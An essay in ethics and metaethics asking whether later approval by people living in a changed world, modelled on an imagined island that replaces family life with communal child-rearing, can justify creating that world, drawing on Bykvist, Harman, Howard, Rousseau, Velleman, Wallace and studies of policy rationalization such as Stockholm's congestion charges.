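# Can a World We Reject Be Justified by the Value It Would Have Once It Exists?

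## The question and a table for stating it

People sometimes reject a state of affairs while knowing that those who came to live in it would be glad of it. Parents make choices that a child resists now and will approve of later. Founders of states have counted on their laws to produce citizens who would approve of those laws. Philosophers disagree about how, if at all, predicted approval should affect a decision made now. The question belongs to ethics because it concerns what people have reason to do, and to metaethics, the study of what value is, because the answer depends partly on whether things have value independently of anyone's valuing them.

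In an imagined island society, people live in families. They could switch to a system in which nurses raise all the children in common houses and no adult knows which children are their own. The islanders find the idea repellent. They also know, from reliable reports of another island that made the change, that within a generation or so people would prize the new system and look back on family life as bearable but cramped. The islanders are free to choose, but they have only their present values to guide them. Does this future approval give them any reason to switch?

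*Present values are* the values of the islanders, who must decide whether to create the new world. *Later values* are the values people would hold in that world. *Later endorsement* is a preference, based on later values, that the islanders created the new world rather than stayed as they were.

### The attitude table

Two sets of values and two worlds make four judgements, and a small grid keeps them apart. The philosopher Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, uses such a grid for one person choosing between possible lives, a problem he took up again in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010). In one of his examples a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. Each row of the grid stands for a world in which the person has attitudes, and each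 column for a life that those attitudes are about. A positive number means that the person favours the life, a negative number that he disfavours it, and zero that he is neutral. With whole ways of life in place of one person's lives, and some invented numbers for the islanders, the grid becomes an *attitude table*:

| | Present world | New world |
|---|---|---|
| By present values | 6 | −4 |
| By later values | 1 | 9 |

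The top row is the islanders' view today: they like their own way of life and dislike the other. The bottom row is the view from inside the new world, where people are lukewarm about families and strongly favour the common houses. Now change the bottom row:

| | Present world | New world |
|---|---|---|
| By present values | 6 | −4 |
| By later values | 1 | 3 |

People in the new world still prefer it, though by 2 points instead of 8, so both versions include later endorsement. But they favour their world more strongly than the present islanders favour theirs in the first version (9 against 6), and less strongly in the second (3 against 6). Anyone who argues only from later endorsement must judge both moves the same way. Someone who cares how strongly people favour the life they actually lead can approve of the first move and reject the second. Bykvist's own theory of well-being would support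 these judgements if it were extended from a person to a society.

Comparing 9 with 6 requires more than comparing 9 with 1, however, because the 9 and the 1 belong to the same people, while the 9 and the 6 belong to people formed by different worlds. Bykvist sets up the grid without assuming that comparisons between differently formed people make sense. If they do not, nothing rules out multiplying the second version's bottom row by three, which turns 1 and 3 into 3 and 9. The later islanders still prefer the new world and still favour both worlds, so no fact about them has changed, yet the new world now beats the present one by 9 to 6. The contrast between the two versions is therefore real only if strength of favouring has a common unit across the rows. The example stipulates such a unit, but it is harder to establish whether actual people's attitudes share one.

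Later endorsement is also weaker than it sounds. It depends only on which number in the bottom row is larger, so a row of −8 and −2 would count, even though people would dislike their life in the new world, because they would still prefer it to the old one. Bykvist uses headaches to illustrate the difference between preferring and favouring. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they are neutral about not having one, and adding many satisfied wishes not to have headaches does not make a life better.

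Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes keep the same strength throughout a life in a given world, so the table leaves out conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. This simplification matters more for a society than for a fiddler. The islanders can't ignore such conflicts, because the first parents to hand over their children would live in the new world with their present values, perhaps for the rest of their lives. Neither row describes these parents, so a full accounting would have to count their misery separately.

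### Endorsement on both sides

A world is *self-endorsing* when the values people hold in it favour it over the alternative. The present world and the new world are both self-endorsing in both versions of the table. This is probably usual when the two worlds differ in their customs, as a story from the Greek historian Herodotus illustrates. Darius, the Persian king, asked some Greeks at his court what payment they would take to eat the bodies of their dead fathers, and they said they would not do it for any sum. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead, what they would take to burn them. They cried out and begged him not to speak of such a thing.

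If an islander says "we should move, because we would be glad of it", another can therefore reply that those who stay will be glad they stayed. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, makes the same point about a person who can spend an evening working on a paper or catching up with an old friend. She will be glad of her choice either way, so her gladness about the paper cannot show that working on it was the better choice. Howard concludes that predicted attitudes can help justify a decision only when compared with the attitudes the alternatives would produce. Even this comparison does not always help. Bykvist describes an unmarried person who would prefer marriage if he stayed single and the single life if he married, so neither of his worlds is self-endorsing.

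### What changes, and in whom

The move from the top row to the bottom row could happen in two ways. First, the islanders may be wrong about some fact. For example, they may believe that children in common houses grow up sickly and withdrawn. Learning otherwise would give them an ordinary reason to reconsider, and they would raise their −4 to something like 7 before living there for even a day. Second, they may know all the facts about the children and still rate the new world at −4, because they think parents owe a special devotion to their own children. Living in the common houses would then change what they value without teaching them anything they had missed.

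Adding the fact that the islanders will come to approve turns some cases of the second kind into the first, but not all, because Bykvist finds that this move works only for some attitudes. A bachelor may favour marriage on the condition that he would still favour it once married, and learning that he would not is enough to put him off. But a person whose ideal is to be honest and healthy in later life wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. If the islanders' objection to the common houses is like a distaste for unfamiliar food, learning that it will pass may remove it, but if the objection is an ideal, they can take the same news as a description of how they would be corrupted.

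Endorsing a world is also different from enjoying it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, studies people who justify choices by the gladness they expect to feel. Being glad of something in this sense means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, and Harman notes that it "is not feeling happy". A nurse in the common houses might be tired and short-tempered most days and still want no other life. A visitor who found everyone cheerful would not yet know how to fill in the bottom row of the table.

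Howard also separates endorsement from acceptance. A parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money without thinking that the gamble was justified, and Howard reserves "endorsement" for an attitude that includes approval of the decision. Later endorsement in the attitude table is weaker, since the table ranks only worlds, not the decisions that create them. People in the new world could prefer it to any other and still think that their grandparents should not have created it.

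It also matters whose attitudes these are. When an adult islander moves and gradually comes round, the later attitudes are her own. Harman's simplest example has this form. An author wonders whether to stay in and work on a paper or go to a film, and sees that tomorrow she will be glad to have worked.

The islanders' small children would exist whichever way the vote went, but someone else is choosing what they will come to value. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown of the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and he later blessed his father for it on television. If the story is true, the father could have predicted the blessing. Howard's intuition, which most readers will share, is that the father was still not permitted to break the boy's legs. No comparable objection applies to a grown man who chooses to have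 his own gait altered for his art.

The choice can also determine who exists. Harman discusses a girl who has a baby at fourteen and later, loving the child, does not wish that she had waited, although waiting would have made her own life much better. Had she waited, that child would never have been born. A change in the island's family life would likewise alter who has children with whom and when, so after a few generations nobody in the new world would have existed in the old one. Bykvist's grid cannot include such people, because it has a number in every cell and they have no attitudes in the present world. They would prize the common houses if they came to exist. If the islanders don't make the change, these people will never exist, so none of them will be deprived of the houses.

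### Three things later endorsement might do

Suppose that the islanders are certain of the bottom row. The later endorsement could still bear on their decision in quite different ways.

Their later endorsement might be evidence that their first rejection was a mistake. Harman's author expects to be glad tomorrow of having worked tonight, and infers that working is the better choice. The deadline or the improvement in the paper justifies the work; as Howard observes, the gladness itself does not. An author who saw those facts clearly could forget the prediction and lose nothing. If later endorsement is evidence in this way on the island, then something else makes the common houses good, and the approval is a sign of it, as a thermometer reading is a sign of fever. We would then need to know whether the approval is a reliable sign.

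Or the endorsement might be part of what makes the new world good. People who prized their life in the common houses would then have a better life than people who lived an outwardly identical life but merely put up with it. The islanders could still be right that the common houses would be dreadful for people with their present attitudes, even if the houses would be good for people who had come to love them. On this view, the strength of the endorsement matters, since a contribution of 9 is presumably worth more than a contribution of 3.

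Endorsement might instead justify the choice itself, by answering a person who could complain about it. On Howard's reading, a parent who tells a child "you'll be glad I made you take piano lessons" is claiming that the lessons are a permissible way to treat this child, even if they aren't the best use of anyone's time. This kind of justification is owed to particular people. The approval of people in the new world may justify the choice to them, but it is much less clear why it should satisfy a grandmother who votes against the move, loses, and dies before anyone's attitudes have changed.

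Approval can play one of these roles without playing the others. If an upbringing in the common houses would make people approve of whatever went on there, their approval would be worthless as evidence, like the reading of a stuck thermometer. The life might still be better because they prized it. Neither point would settle whether the islanders may bring up children to approve in this way.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

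Rousseau describes a political form of the problem in *The Social Contract* (1762). His lawgiver is a founder who drafts a people's institutions but has no power to enact them. Good laws demand continual sacrifices, and individuals who judge every plan by their private interest cannot see what they would gain in return. Citizens with a developed social spirit could see it, but only the institutions can produce that spirit. Rousseau writes that "the effect would have to become the cause" for a new people to appreciate sound laws before living under them.

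In the attitude table, the case for the laws lies in the bottom row, but the decision belongs to people in the top row. Rousseau does not let the founder bypass them, because only the general will, the people's will for their common good, can bind individuals, and nobody can be sure that a proposal agrees with it until the people have voted freely. So the founder may not use force, and argument will not convince his audience. Rousseau's solution is religion. Founders have credited their own wisdom to the gods and so persuaded people whom they could not convince. But the voters then adopt the laws out of reverence, not because they see any merit in them, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for a free vote.

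Rousseau also describes the change in the people in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He writes, just before he introduces the lawgiver, that the people always wills the good but does not always see it. That is a failure of knowledge, so later approval could be good evidence that the people now sees a good that was there all along. About a page later, he writes that the lawgiver must feel able to change human nature, taking away people's own resources and giving them new ones that are alien to them. Later approval would then be a different kind of evidence, because the lawgiver would have remade the people who give it.

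Elsewhere in the book Rousseau gives such approval no weight. Answering Aristotle's claim that some people are born for slavery, he writes that slaves lose even the desire to escape from their chains and come to love their servitude, just as the companions of Ulysses loved living as beasts. Force made the first slaves, and their condition then made them attached to it. If we enter those attitudes in a table, slavery counts as a self-endorsing world. Rousseau therefore cannot rest the case for the lawgiver on the citizens' later approval alone, and the free vote he adds must take place before the laws have formed anyone.

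## What being glad afterwards shows about the choice

A fourteen-year-old girl reasons that she should conceive a baby now because, if she does, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. A writer reasons that she should stay in to work because she will be glad of it tomorrow. Harman's puzzle is that the writer seems to reason well and the girl badly, even though both predictions are true and both arguments move from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it".

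Being glad about a choice afterwards is sometimes clearly no evidence that it was a good one. A drug might make someone delighted with choices that were ruining her, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a costly expedition had been worth it. The girl's case is harder because her later preference will have neither fault. She will understand what she lost by becoming a mother early, and nobody would call her unreasonable for being glad her child exists.

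Like the islanders, the girl would be glad whichever she chose, because if she waited she would love a different child, born in her twenties. The reasoning supports both choices, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. But this doesn't show where the mistake is or why the reasoning is so useful to the author.

### A principle behind the inference

Harman proposes a general rule, *Reflection for Desires*, that would make the inference sound. Under this rule, you should already prefer that something be the case if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that your knowledge and judgement of value will be no worse then than they are now.

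"Prefer" here means an overall verdict. Someone can want a slice of cake and also want to refuse it, but she should not hold both as her final view. Rationality already requires that a person's final preferences be consistent at any one time, so it might also require that they fit the final preferences she expects to have later. This rule completes the girl's argument. She will reasonably prefer to have conceived, so she should prefer it now, and so she should do it. But the rule applies only once she has decided to conceive, because until then she cannot predict which preference she will have. It therefore could not help her decide, though it could confirm a decision she had already made.

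This rule is modelled on a principle about belief, a version of which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated in 1984. On this principle, if you know that by tomorrow you will have studied the forecast with a clear head and will be 80 per cent confident of rain on Sunday, you should be 80 per cent confident today. Your later self knows at least as much as you do, so you should treat her as an expert. Philosophers dispute whether any version of this principle is true, but it has an obvious rationale. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about Sunday's weather doesn't change between today and tomorrow. Reflection for Desires would have a similar rationale if preferences were also supposed to match something fixed, such as whatever is best.

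### Two counterexamples

Harman argues that they have no such aim. A girl who has decided to conceive meets every condition of the rule, since she can foresee that she will reasonably prefer having conceived, and she expects her judgment to be no worse then. The rule implies that she should now prefer to conceive, but she should prefer to wait.

The second counterexample concerns the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie. They can give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and may let him follow speech. They have deaf friends whose interests, friendships and character grew out of deaf culture, and who don't wish anyone had cured them. The parents can foresee that without the implant, Stevie will become such a person, that they will love him as he is, and that they will be glad they left him deaf. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant.

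Harman uses the case of the deaf child to answer the objection that love has warped these later preferences and made them unreasonable. A defender of the rule could say that if one outcome is better than another in every way a person should care about, and she can see this, she should prefer it. The teenage mother's case does not test this claim, because her actual child would never have existed if she had waited, so waiting would not have been better in every way. Stevie would have existed with or without the implant, and on Harman's assumptions his life, his parents' lives and the world as a whole would all have gone better with it. When he is twenty, his parents may still reasonably prefer the man they know to a hearing man with a different character and sense of himself.

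The parents' preference changes because they come to love the grown Stevie, and they need not have learned anything or become better judges. Their attachment to him makes it reasonable to be glad of the deafness that shaped him. They don't have that attachment when he is a baby, so it can't support a preference then for leaving him deaf. The girl is in the same position before she has a child to love. Attachment doesn't justify beliefs in this way, because growing fond of someone does not give anyone a reason to believe what is false.

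Harman acknowledges that her premise about deafness is controversial. She holds that deafness closes off important possibilities and that the experiences peculiar to deaf life do not make up for them. Howard disagrees, arguing that losing some possibilities does not make the remaining ones worse, and that a mother who declines the implant may be making the right decision for a bad reason. Much of Harman's case does not depend on settling this disagreement. To refute the rule, she needs only to deny that the parents *ought* to prefer leaving Stevie deaf, and someone who thinks either choice is acceptable can deny that too. The girl's case refutes the rule without any premise about deafness. The disputed premise matters for her more surprising claim that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about.

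Harman also does not think parents should remove every trait that makes a child's life harder. In her view, parents who could change a child's race or sexual orientation to spare the child prejudice should not do so, and she says it is hard to explain why deafness is different. She suggests that the burdens of race and sexual orientation come almost entirely from other people's bad attitudes, while many burdens of deafness do not.

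Both counterexamples involve love for a particular person, and the philosopher Philip Pettit raised the worry that the rule might hold everywhere else. Harman replies that once the general rule has failed, nothing supports a restricted version. She also applies her result to a case from Derek Parfit that involves no loved one. On Thursday you would choose a painful operation on Sunday over a more painful one on Saturday. On Sunday you wake up and can't remember whether you had the Saturday operation or are about to have the Sunday one. You hope you had Saturday's, because then it is over. Some philosophers call this hope irrational because the same preference would have been absurd on Thursday. If Harman is right, their argument fails, since what it is reasonable to prefer can change with a person's position in time.

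### Weaker rules, and what remains

A more modest rule would be that foreseen gladness makes a choice reasonable, though not necessarily the one to take. This avoids the contradiction, because conceiving and waiting could both be reasonable. But this rule fails in the girl's case. Her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this. Likewise, the fact that both of the islanders' worlds are self-endorsing does not by itself make both choices acceptable.

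Harman gives a counterexample to the proposal that a person who will be glad either way should choose what she will be *most* glad of. Mary has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, though, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence. The proposal therefore implies that she should have the fifth child. But love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, whether or not the choice that led to them was a good one.

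To use invented numbers, suppose that Mary with four children would rate her life at 7 and life with a fifth child at 4. With the fifth child, she would rate her life at 5 and life without that child at −5. Her preference for the life she has would be stronger in the second case, by 10 points against 3, although she would favour that life less, at 5 against 7. So the example is evidence against comparing how strongly people prefer their world to the alternative, but not against comparing how much they favour the lives they lead.

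None of these cases refutes the narrower rule that you should do something if you will be glad you did it and would regret not doing it. Harman suspects that this rule might fail too. If attachment can make people reasonably glad of a bad choice, a terrible experience might make them reasonably regret a good one. She considers torture, but a mother who underwent torture to save her child would hardly wish she had refused. Harman finds no convincing example and leaves the question open.

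Predicted gladness can still serve as evidence. Harman thinks the author's case is typical because whatever makes an act worth doing usually also makes people glad of it. Predicting that she will be glad therefore normally gives a person some reason to believe that she should act, though further facts can defeat that reason. Harman's partial list of such facts includes that the gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for or attachment to someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Someone who can see that one of these holds should stop relying on her predicted gladness, but if she relies on it unaware that one holds, she has reasoned well and been unlucky.

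### Choosing for someone else

Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard discusses, defended a version of the parent's "you'll be glad I did it". He compared parental interference to a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom, and he called what the parents hope for "future-oriented consent". Howard sees the attraction of this view, because parents who disagree about whether home or school is better for a particular child can at least ask what that child will come to think, which gives the child's own view some authority.

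John Rawls thought that later acceptance could not justify so much. He imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment, perhaps electric shocks, replaces a patient's philosophical belief with another, after which the patient sincerely endorses both the new belief and the treatment. She is glad only because the psychiatrist treated her, which explains her gladness but does not justify what he did. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later acceptance too quickly, because every value has some causal history and parents shape their children's values all the time without asking. If the patient has developed values that she can defend with reasons of her own, her endorsement is more than an implanted reflex. The people of the common houses could presumably defend their values this way, but many of their reasons would appeal to values that the present islanders do not hold.

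Howard also thinks Harman's list of defeaters is too broad, because almost anything parents do that affects a child's character will produce gladness of the kinds Harman discounts. The list would rule out appeals to later gladness even for piano lessons and camping trips, leaving few cases besides things like bedtimes. Howard instead turns the requirement to compare alternatives into a test. A choice made for another person gains real support if she would reasonably be glad of it *and* would reasonably regret the alternative. The same test applies to choices people make for themselves. For example, someone hesitating at a karaoke night has enough reason to sing if she will be glad she did and would be sorry if she didn't.

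This test often doesn't settle the choice. Stevie would reasonably be glad with or without the implant, so Howard concludes that Stevie's parents must decide on other grounds. He warns that an inconclusive comparison does not make the options equally good. The clown's son would also be glad either way, but Howard distinguishes between the two attitudes. The father has to admit that his son's gladness about broken legs might be a way of coping with the narrow life his father had left him, while he has no such doubt about his son's gladness at having healthy legs.

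On the island, people in either world would be glad of their own world, so Howard's test cannot settle the choice unless there is reason to discount the gladness in one of them. Harman's account does not settle it either. It explains why the girl's future love for her child is no reason to conceive, but the judgement that she should wait comes from comparing the two lives directly. The islanders and their possible successors disagree about that kind of comparison.

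### Asking people who have made the change

Perhaps the islanders cannot make the comparison, because they have never lived the other way. L. A. Paul's central claim in *Transformative Choice* (2015), a set of replies to critics, is similarly that becoming a parent is a transformative experience, and that nobody can know what it is like beforehand, just as a person who has never seen colour can't know what it is like to see red. If a woman can't know what being a parent would be like, she can't work out how good it would be for her, and so can't choose rationally on that basis.

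Harman (2015) rejects both steps in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend with a first baby, and loving her own child was much as she had imagined. Prospective parents cannot know whether their baby will sleep well or badly, but they can know a good deal about what each would be like. Even if they could not know this, they could rely on what other people tell them. Harman imagines a box that many people have opened. All of them report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, and their lives do seem more fulfilling since. It is rational to open the box on this evidence without any idea of what is inside. Likewise, Cecile, a woman who cannot imagine unconditional love or months of broken sleep, can learn whether parenthood would be worth it by talking to parents and to people who never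 had children.

But parents' gladness may mislead. When asked whether having a child made her life better, a mother may instead answer whether she is glad that her child exists. Harman therefore distinguishes a second kind of transformative experience, one that changes what a person can reasonably prefer, whether or not she could have imagined it. She suggests asking people for their reasons. Cecile should discount a mother's answer if her main reason is that she would otherwise not have had her daughter, but can rely on it if the mother has thought about what the child brought her, what she gave up and how her life would have gone without the child.

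The islanders could question their informants in the same way. They would learn little from "I can't imagine myself without the forty children I grew up with," but more from "Our old people are never alone, and no child is at the mercy of one cruel father." The method is more limited here than in Cecile's case. She presumably weighs sleep, freedom and love roughly as her friends do, but people on the other island no longer weigh a parent's devotion to her own child as the islanders do. Their verdict therefore combines facts the islanders can use with a standard the islanders reject.

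Reflection for Desires applies only if one's later judgement of value is no worse than one's present judgement. By the islanders' present values, people raised in the common houses have become blind to something parents owe their children, but by the later values, the islanders have not yet learned to see how cramped they are. So even if the rule were true, the islanders would have to decide who judges better before applying it, and more testimony from the same people would not settle that.

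### Glad of a life and critical of its origin

Velleman (2008) argues in *Persons in Prospect* that the teenage mother can consistently judge that she should have waited and be glad that she didn't. She can hold both judgements without reservation because she thinks of the child in two ways. His birth is something to regret when she thinks of him under a description, as the baby she had at fourteen, but something to be thankful for when she thinks of him as the boy she has held and talked to. Love requires the second way of thinking, since nobody can love a person she knows only by description. Before the birth the mother had only descriptions, so she could choose to have a child but not this particular one. Her future love therefore gave her no reason to go ahead.

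Harman and Velleman agree that the girl should wait, but they disagree about value. Harman holds that some outcomes really are better than others, and that attachment can make it reasonable to prefer the worse one. Velleman holds that value depends on which attitudes make sense for people to have. Sensible attitudes can support conflicting values, and this is a problem only if someone has to act on them. The mother can accept the conflict because looking back requires no action, but a girl who is still deciding cannot.

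Parfit suggested that a child who is glad to be alive would waive any complaint about the circumstances of his birth. Velleman replies that the child can be thankful for his existence and still hold that his mother wronged him, because she owed any child of hers a better start. A person can hardly help being attached to himself, and Velleman thinks it rather cruel to create people in bad circumstances and count on that attachment to make them grateful. If he is right, even people who later endorse the outcome can still complain about the choice. Someone raised in the common houses could prefer her world to any other and still resent its designers for treating her upbringing as an experiment.

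In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his book on regret, Wallace reaches a similar conclusion about the mother by a different argument. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer on balance that it happened, so that one would not undo it if one could. Loving a person involves affirming her existence, which commits one to affirming whatever her existence required. Wallace calls this the *affirmation dynamic*. The mother therefore cannot wholly regret her decision to conceive, but this does not make the decision justified. Thomas Nagel's review of the book in the *London Review of Books* (2014) relays an example in which a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes. You cannot wish that he had kept his promise, but he still should have kept it.

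Here Wallace disagrees with Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, abandoning his family for the South Seas. Williams held that the painter's success there justified the desertion to him after the fact. Wallace thinks it could not. As Nagel explains, Wallace also thinks the painter is in a worse position than the mother. The person she wronged is her child, who is glad to exist and so has no reason to wish the decision undone. The painter's wife and children have lives of their own, and their grievance is undiminished, so he should be torn about having left them.

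The founders of the common houses would resemble the painter at first. Parents who gave up their children against their own convictions would still be alive, and they would have the same grievance however well the houses turned out. Two generations later those parents would be dead, and nearly everyone left would be glad. Opinion would have changed partly because the people with the strongest objection had died, which does not answer their objection.

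### From one child to a whole society

Wallace applies the affirmation dynamic beyond families. People whose lives centre on expensive pursuits, such as research at a wealthy university, must affirm the conditions that made those pursuits possible, and he believes that these include inequalities nobody could reasonably endorse. The same applies to the more distant past. If someone's ancestors met in a refugee camp, then on his view loving that person commits us to affirming the war that created the camp. Wallace concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming atrocities, and he describes this position as a modest form of nihilism.

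Several philosophers have tried to limit how much of the past we must affirm when we affirm something in the present. Nagel proposes a "statute of limitations", which lets us take the distant past as given and affirm or regret only what came after it. Na'aman (2017), in *Can We Intend the Past?*, reports Niko Kolodny's reply that anyone who intends an end must intend the necessary means, however long ago they occurred. Na'aman rejects an assumption that Nagel and Kolodny share, that affirming the past is like intending it. We can't intend what we believe is impossible, such as bringing about a past war, so looking back doesn't involve choosing between histories. A diner whose burger gave him food poisoning may wish he hadn't eaten it without wishing he had eaten anything else in particular. Similarly, Na'aman can wish that the Holocaust had never happened without preferring a history in which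 the people he loves do not exist.

Kahane (2017), in *History and Persons*, thinks we do have to choose, and finds the choice easy. Most of us owe our existence to past horrors, since without them different people would have been born. Kahane holds that we must still wish those horrors had not happened, even if that means wishing we had never existed. We can still be glad to exist, but only conditionally, in that our existence is good given that the horrors happened. Smilansky (2013), in *Morally, Should We Prefer Never to Have Existed?*, also sees a strong case for preferring that certain events had not occurred, even if we would then never have existed. Kahane reports that Robert Adams resists this view because we regret a war for the sake of the people who suffered in it, and if we also wish that every earlier catastrophe had not happened, we are wishing that those people had never existed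 either.

The dispute affects how much the islanders could learn from a favorable bottom row in their attitude table. If Wallace is right, people will affirm almost any world that contains someone they love, so their affirmation is very weak evidence about the world. If Kahane is right, they can love one another and still prefer that their society had never come about, so the absence of that preference is more informative. On Na'aman's view, they might have no overall preference between the two histories, and then the bottom row would lack the numbers that later endorsement requires. Kahane's position seems the most natural for ordinary cases, since plenty of people are glad to be alive and sincerely wish that the war that brought their grandparents together had never happened.

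Love may also be the wrong explanation of the shift. In *The Ethics of Existence*, Setiya (2014) describes a patient whose doctor warns that any child conceived in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability, though one that people live with happily. Waiting looks like the obvious choice. Yet Setiya argues that once such a child exists, we should often affirm the decision to have her, because an existing person matters morally whether or not anyone loves her. If so, the point extends to societies more easily than Harman's does, because it does not depend on millions of separate attachments. After a few generations in the common houses, even a visitor who loved nobody there would have reason to be glad that the inhabitants existed, though this would not have been a reason to build the houses.

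All of this concerns people who owe their existence to the change, but the island's small children would exist either way. A better comparison for them is Harman's example of someone thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind her laziness and rather likes her habit of challenging authority. The army will make her tough and respectful, and she will come to value those traits. Harman thinks it a mistake to enlist for that reason, but concedes that the mistake is less obvious here. This may be because the teenage mother keeps her old standards and admits that waiting would have been better, whereas the recruit's standards change, so she may not admit that staying out of the army would have been better.

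People raised in the common houses would be more like the recruit. Harman's diagnosis explains how someone can reasonably prefer what she knows to be worse, but they would think their world was better. Attachment might still explain that opinion, and it would help to ask them whether a third island, where they know nobody, should give up family life. A woman who had a son at fourteen can be glad of him and still advise other girls to wait. If the islanders advised against the change, their gladness about their own history would be like hers. If they recommended it, their love for particular people could not be the whole explanation, though the houses might also have taught them the standard by which they judged.

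## Which later endorsements count, and how they arise

Two women who grew up in the common houses might recommend them with equal warmth to a third island. One has worked in several houses, has seen that the children sleep well and settle their quarrels, and has stayed with families elsewhere. The other heard every evening of her childhood that family love is a sickness, and her nurses punished her when she doubted it. Most people would take the first woman's advice more seriously, although both would enter the same numbers in the bottom row of the attitude table.

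Several of Harman's reasons for distrusting predicted gladness concern attachment. The worry about the second woman is how she came to hold the standard she judges by. Later endorsement can come from at least four sources, and real cases usually involve more than one.

The simplest source of later endorsement is *better information*, as when an islander moves to the houses and finds that the children there are not sickly after all. She now approves of the houses by the standard she held before she moved, so she can write home and persuade people who have never left.

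*Acquired taste or skill* is harder to pass on. Someone who has never listened closely to a string quartet may hear only a blur of sound. After two years of lessons, she hears one instrument take up another's tune, and she loves it. No argument could have given her this beforehand, but we can partly check that she hears something new, because she can now tell which violin is flat and a tuning device can confirm it. A man who has learned to like a harsh brand of cigarette has no such evidence to offer. Living with forty near-siblings may take practice too, so the islanders should ask what practised people can notice or do that newcomers can't.

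*Adaptation to what cannot be changed* requires no discovery. A prisoner who used to miss the sea stops thinking about it and grows fond of her quiet cell because it hurt to go on wanting the sea, not because she learned anything new about it.

In *manipulation*, someone wants people to approve of a thing and gets them to approve by a method that would work whatever the thing was like. For example, the designers of the houses might hide the children who do badly and burn every book about families.

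The sources of approval differ in how much less likely approval would be if the houses were bad. Suppose the islanders think there is a 50 per cent chance that the houses are good. If people would approve of good houses 80 per cent of the time and of bad ones 20 per cent of the time, news of approval should raise the islanders' confidence to 80 per cent. If the figures were 95 and 90 per cent, their confidence should rise only to 51 per cent. Approval that comes from adaptation or manipulation is usually closer to the second case.

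### The days around a change

In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, the psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) tested whether people start to view a new law or leader more favourably as soon as it is in place. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the three field studies. In one, Laurin used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in San Francisco for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban took effect had a more favourable view of it than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

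Shortly before a new Ontario law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did there. Those surveyed again just before the law took effect did not change their estimates, but those surveyed again just afterwards recalled having smoked less in those places than they had first reported. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* gives the sample size as 248.

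The third study followed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans, who rated Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their ratings rose once he was in office, even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The rise seemed to come from a stronger sense that the presidency was real, and it did not depend on whether people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion.

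People can't acquire a skill in a few days and have little time to learn how a policy works, so adaptation is the most likely explanation. The rise in critics' ratings also supports this, since we would expect it if people come to approve of things somewhat whether or not they are good. But those ratings rose only slightly, and later endorsement requires critics to prefer having the president, not just to dislike him a little less. The Ontario study measured what smokers remembered, which is even further from endorsement.

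The process may start before the change. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) argue in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* that people find events more desirable as they come to think them more likely. If so, the islanders might start to like the common houses as soon as they believed the vote was lost.

Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends rationalization, in which a person acts, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then adopts them as her own. He thinks this can be useful because instinct or custom may have guided the act better than she knew, and the invented reasons capture some of that guidance. The argument suits a custom that has survived for centuries better than a system that designers drew up last year, so on the island it would favour the family.

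### Congestion charges

Longer records exist for congestion charges, which drivers pay to enter a crowded city centre. Stockholm introduced one in January 2006, against public opposition and after the mayor had promised not to. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys with between 1,600 and about 3,000 responses each. They asked how people would vote in a referendum on the charges. Leaving out the undecided, support ran as follows:

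| Survey | Charges in force | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No | 43% |
| 2005, just before the start | No | 34% |
| April 2006 | Yes | 53% |
| December 2007 | Yes | 65% |
| 2010 | Yes | 67% |
| 2011 | Yes | 68% |

Eliasson finds that changes in people's beliefs about the charges' effects explain little of the shift in support, even though traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent, more than anyone had expected. Slightly more people believed in the benefits in 2006 than before, but by 2010 and 2011 those beliefs had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level while support stayed high. Even among people who said that the charges had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest does not explain the shift either, since support among the drivers who paid most often rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

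Many people also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of voters said they had become more favourable that year. When a 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13 per cent said so. An islander who asks people in the new world whether they always liked it should therefore not rely on the answer.

Resignation cannot fully explain the support for congestion charges in Stockholm, though. The city switched the charges off before the referendum of September 2006, so people voted with the old arrangement back in place, and 53 per cent of valid votes were for bringing the charges back. Eliasson suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that few people had a settled view of congestion charges and so borrowed one from a more familiar issue, at first tolls and taxes and later the environment. This fits none of the four sources neatly, because people may adopt a new comparison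 when it reveals something they had overlooked or when it is successfully advertised.

Living under a congestion charge is not enough to make people approve of it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a study of both Swedish schemes after ten years, finds that public support rose in Stockholm but declined in Gothenburg.

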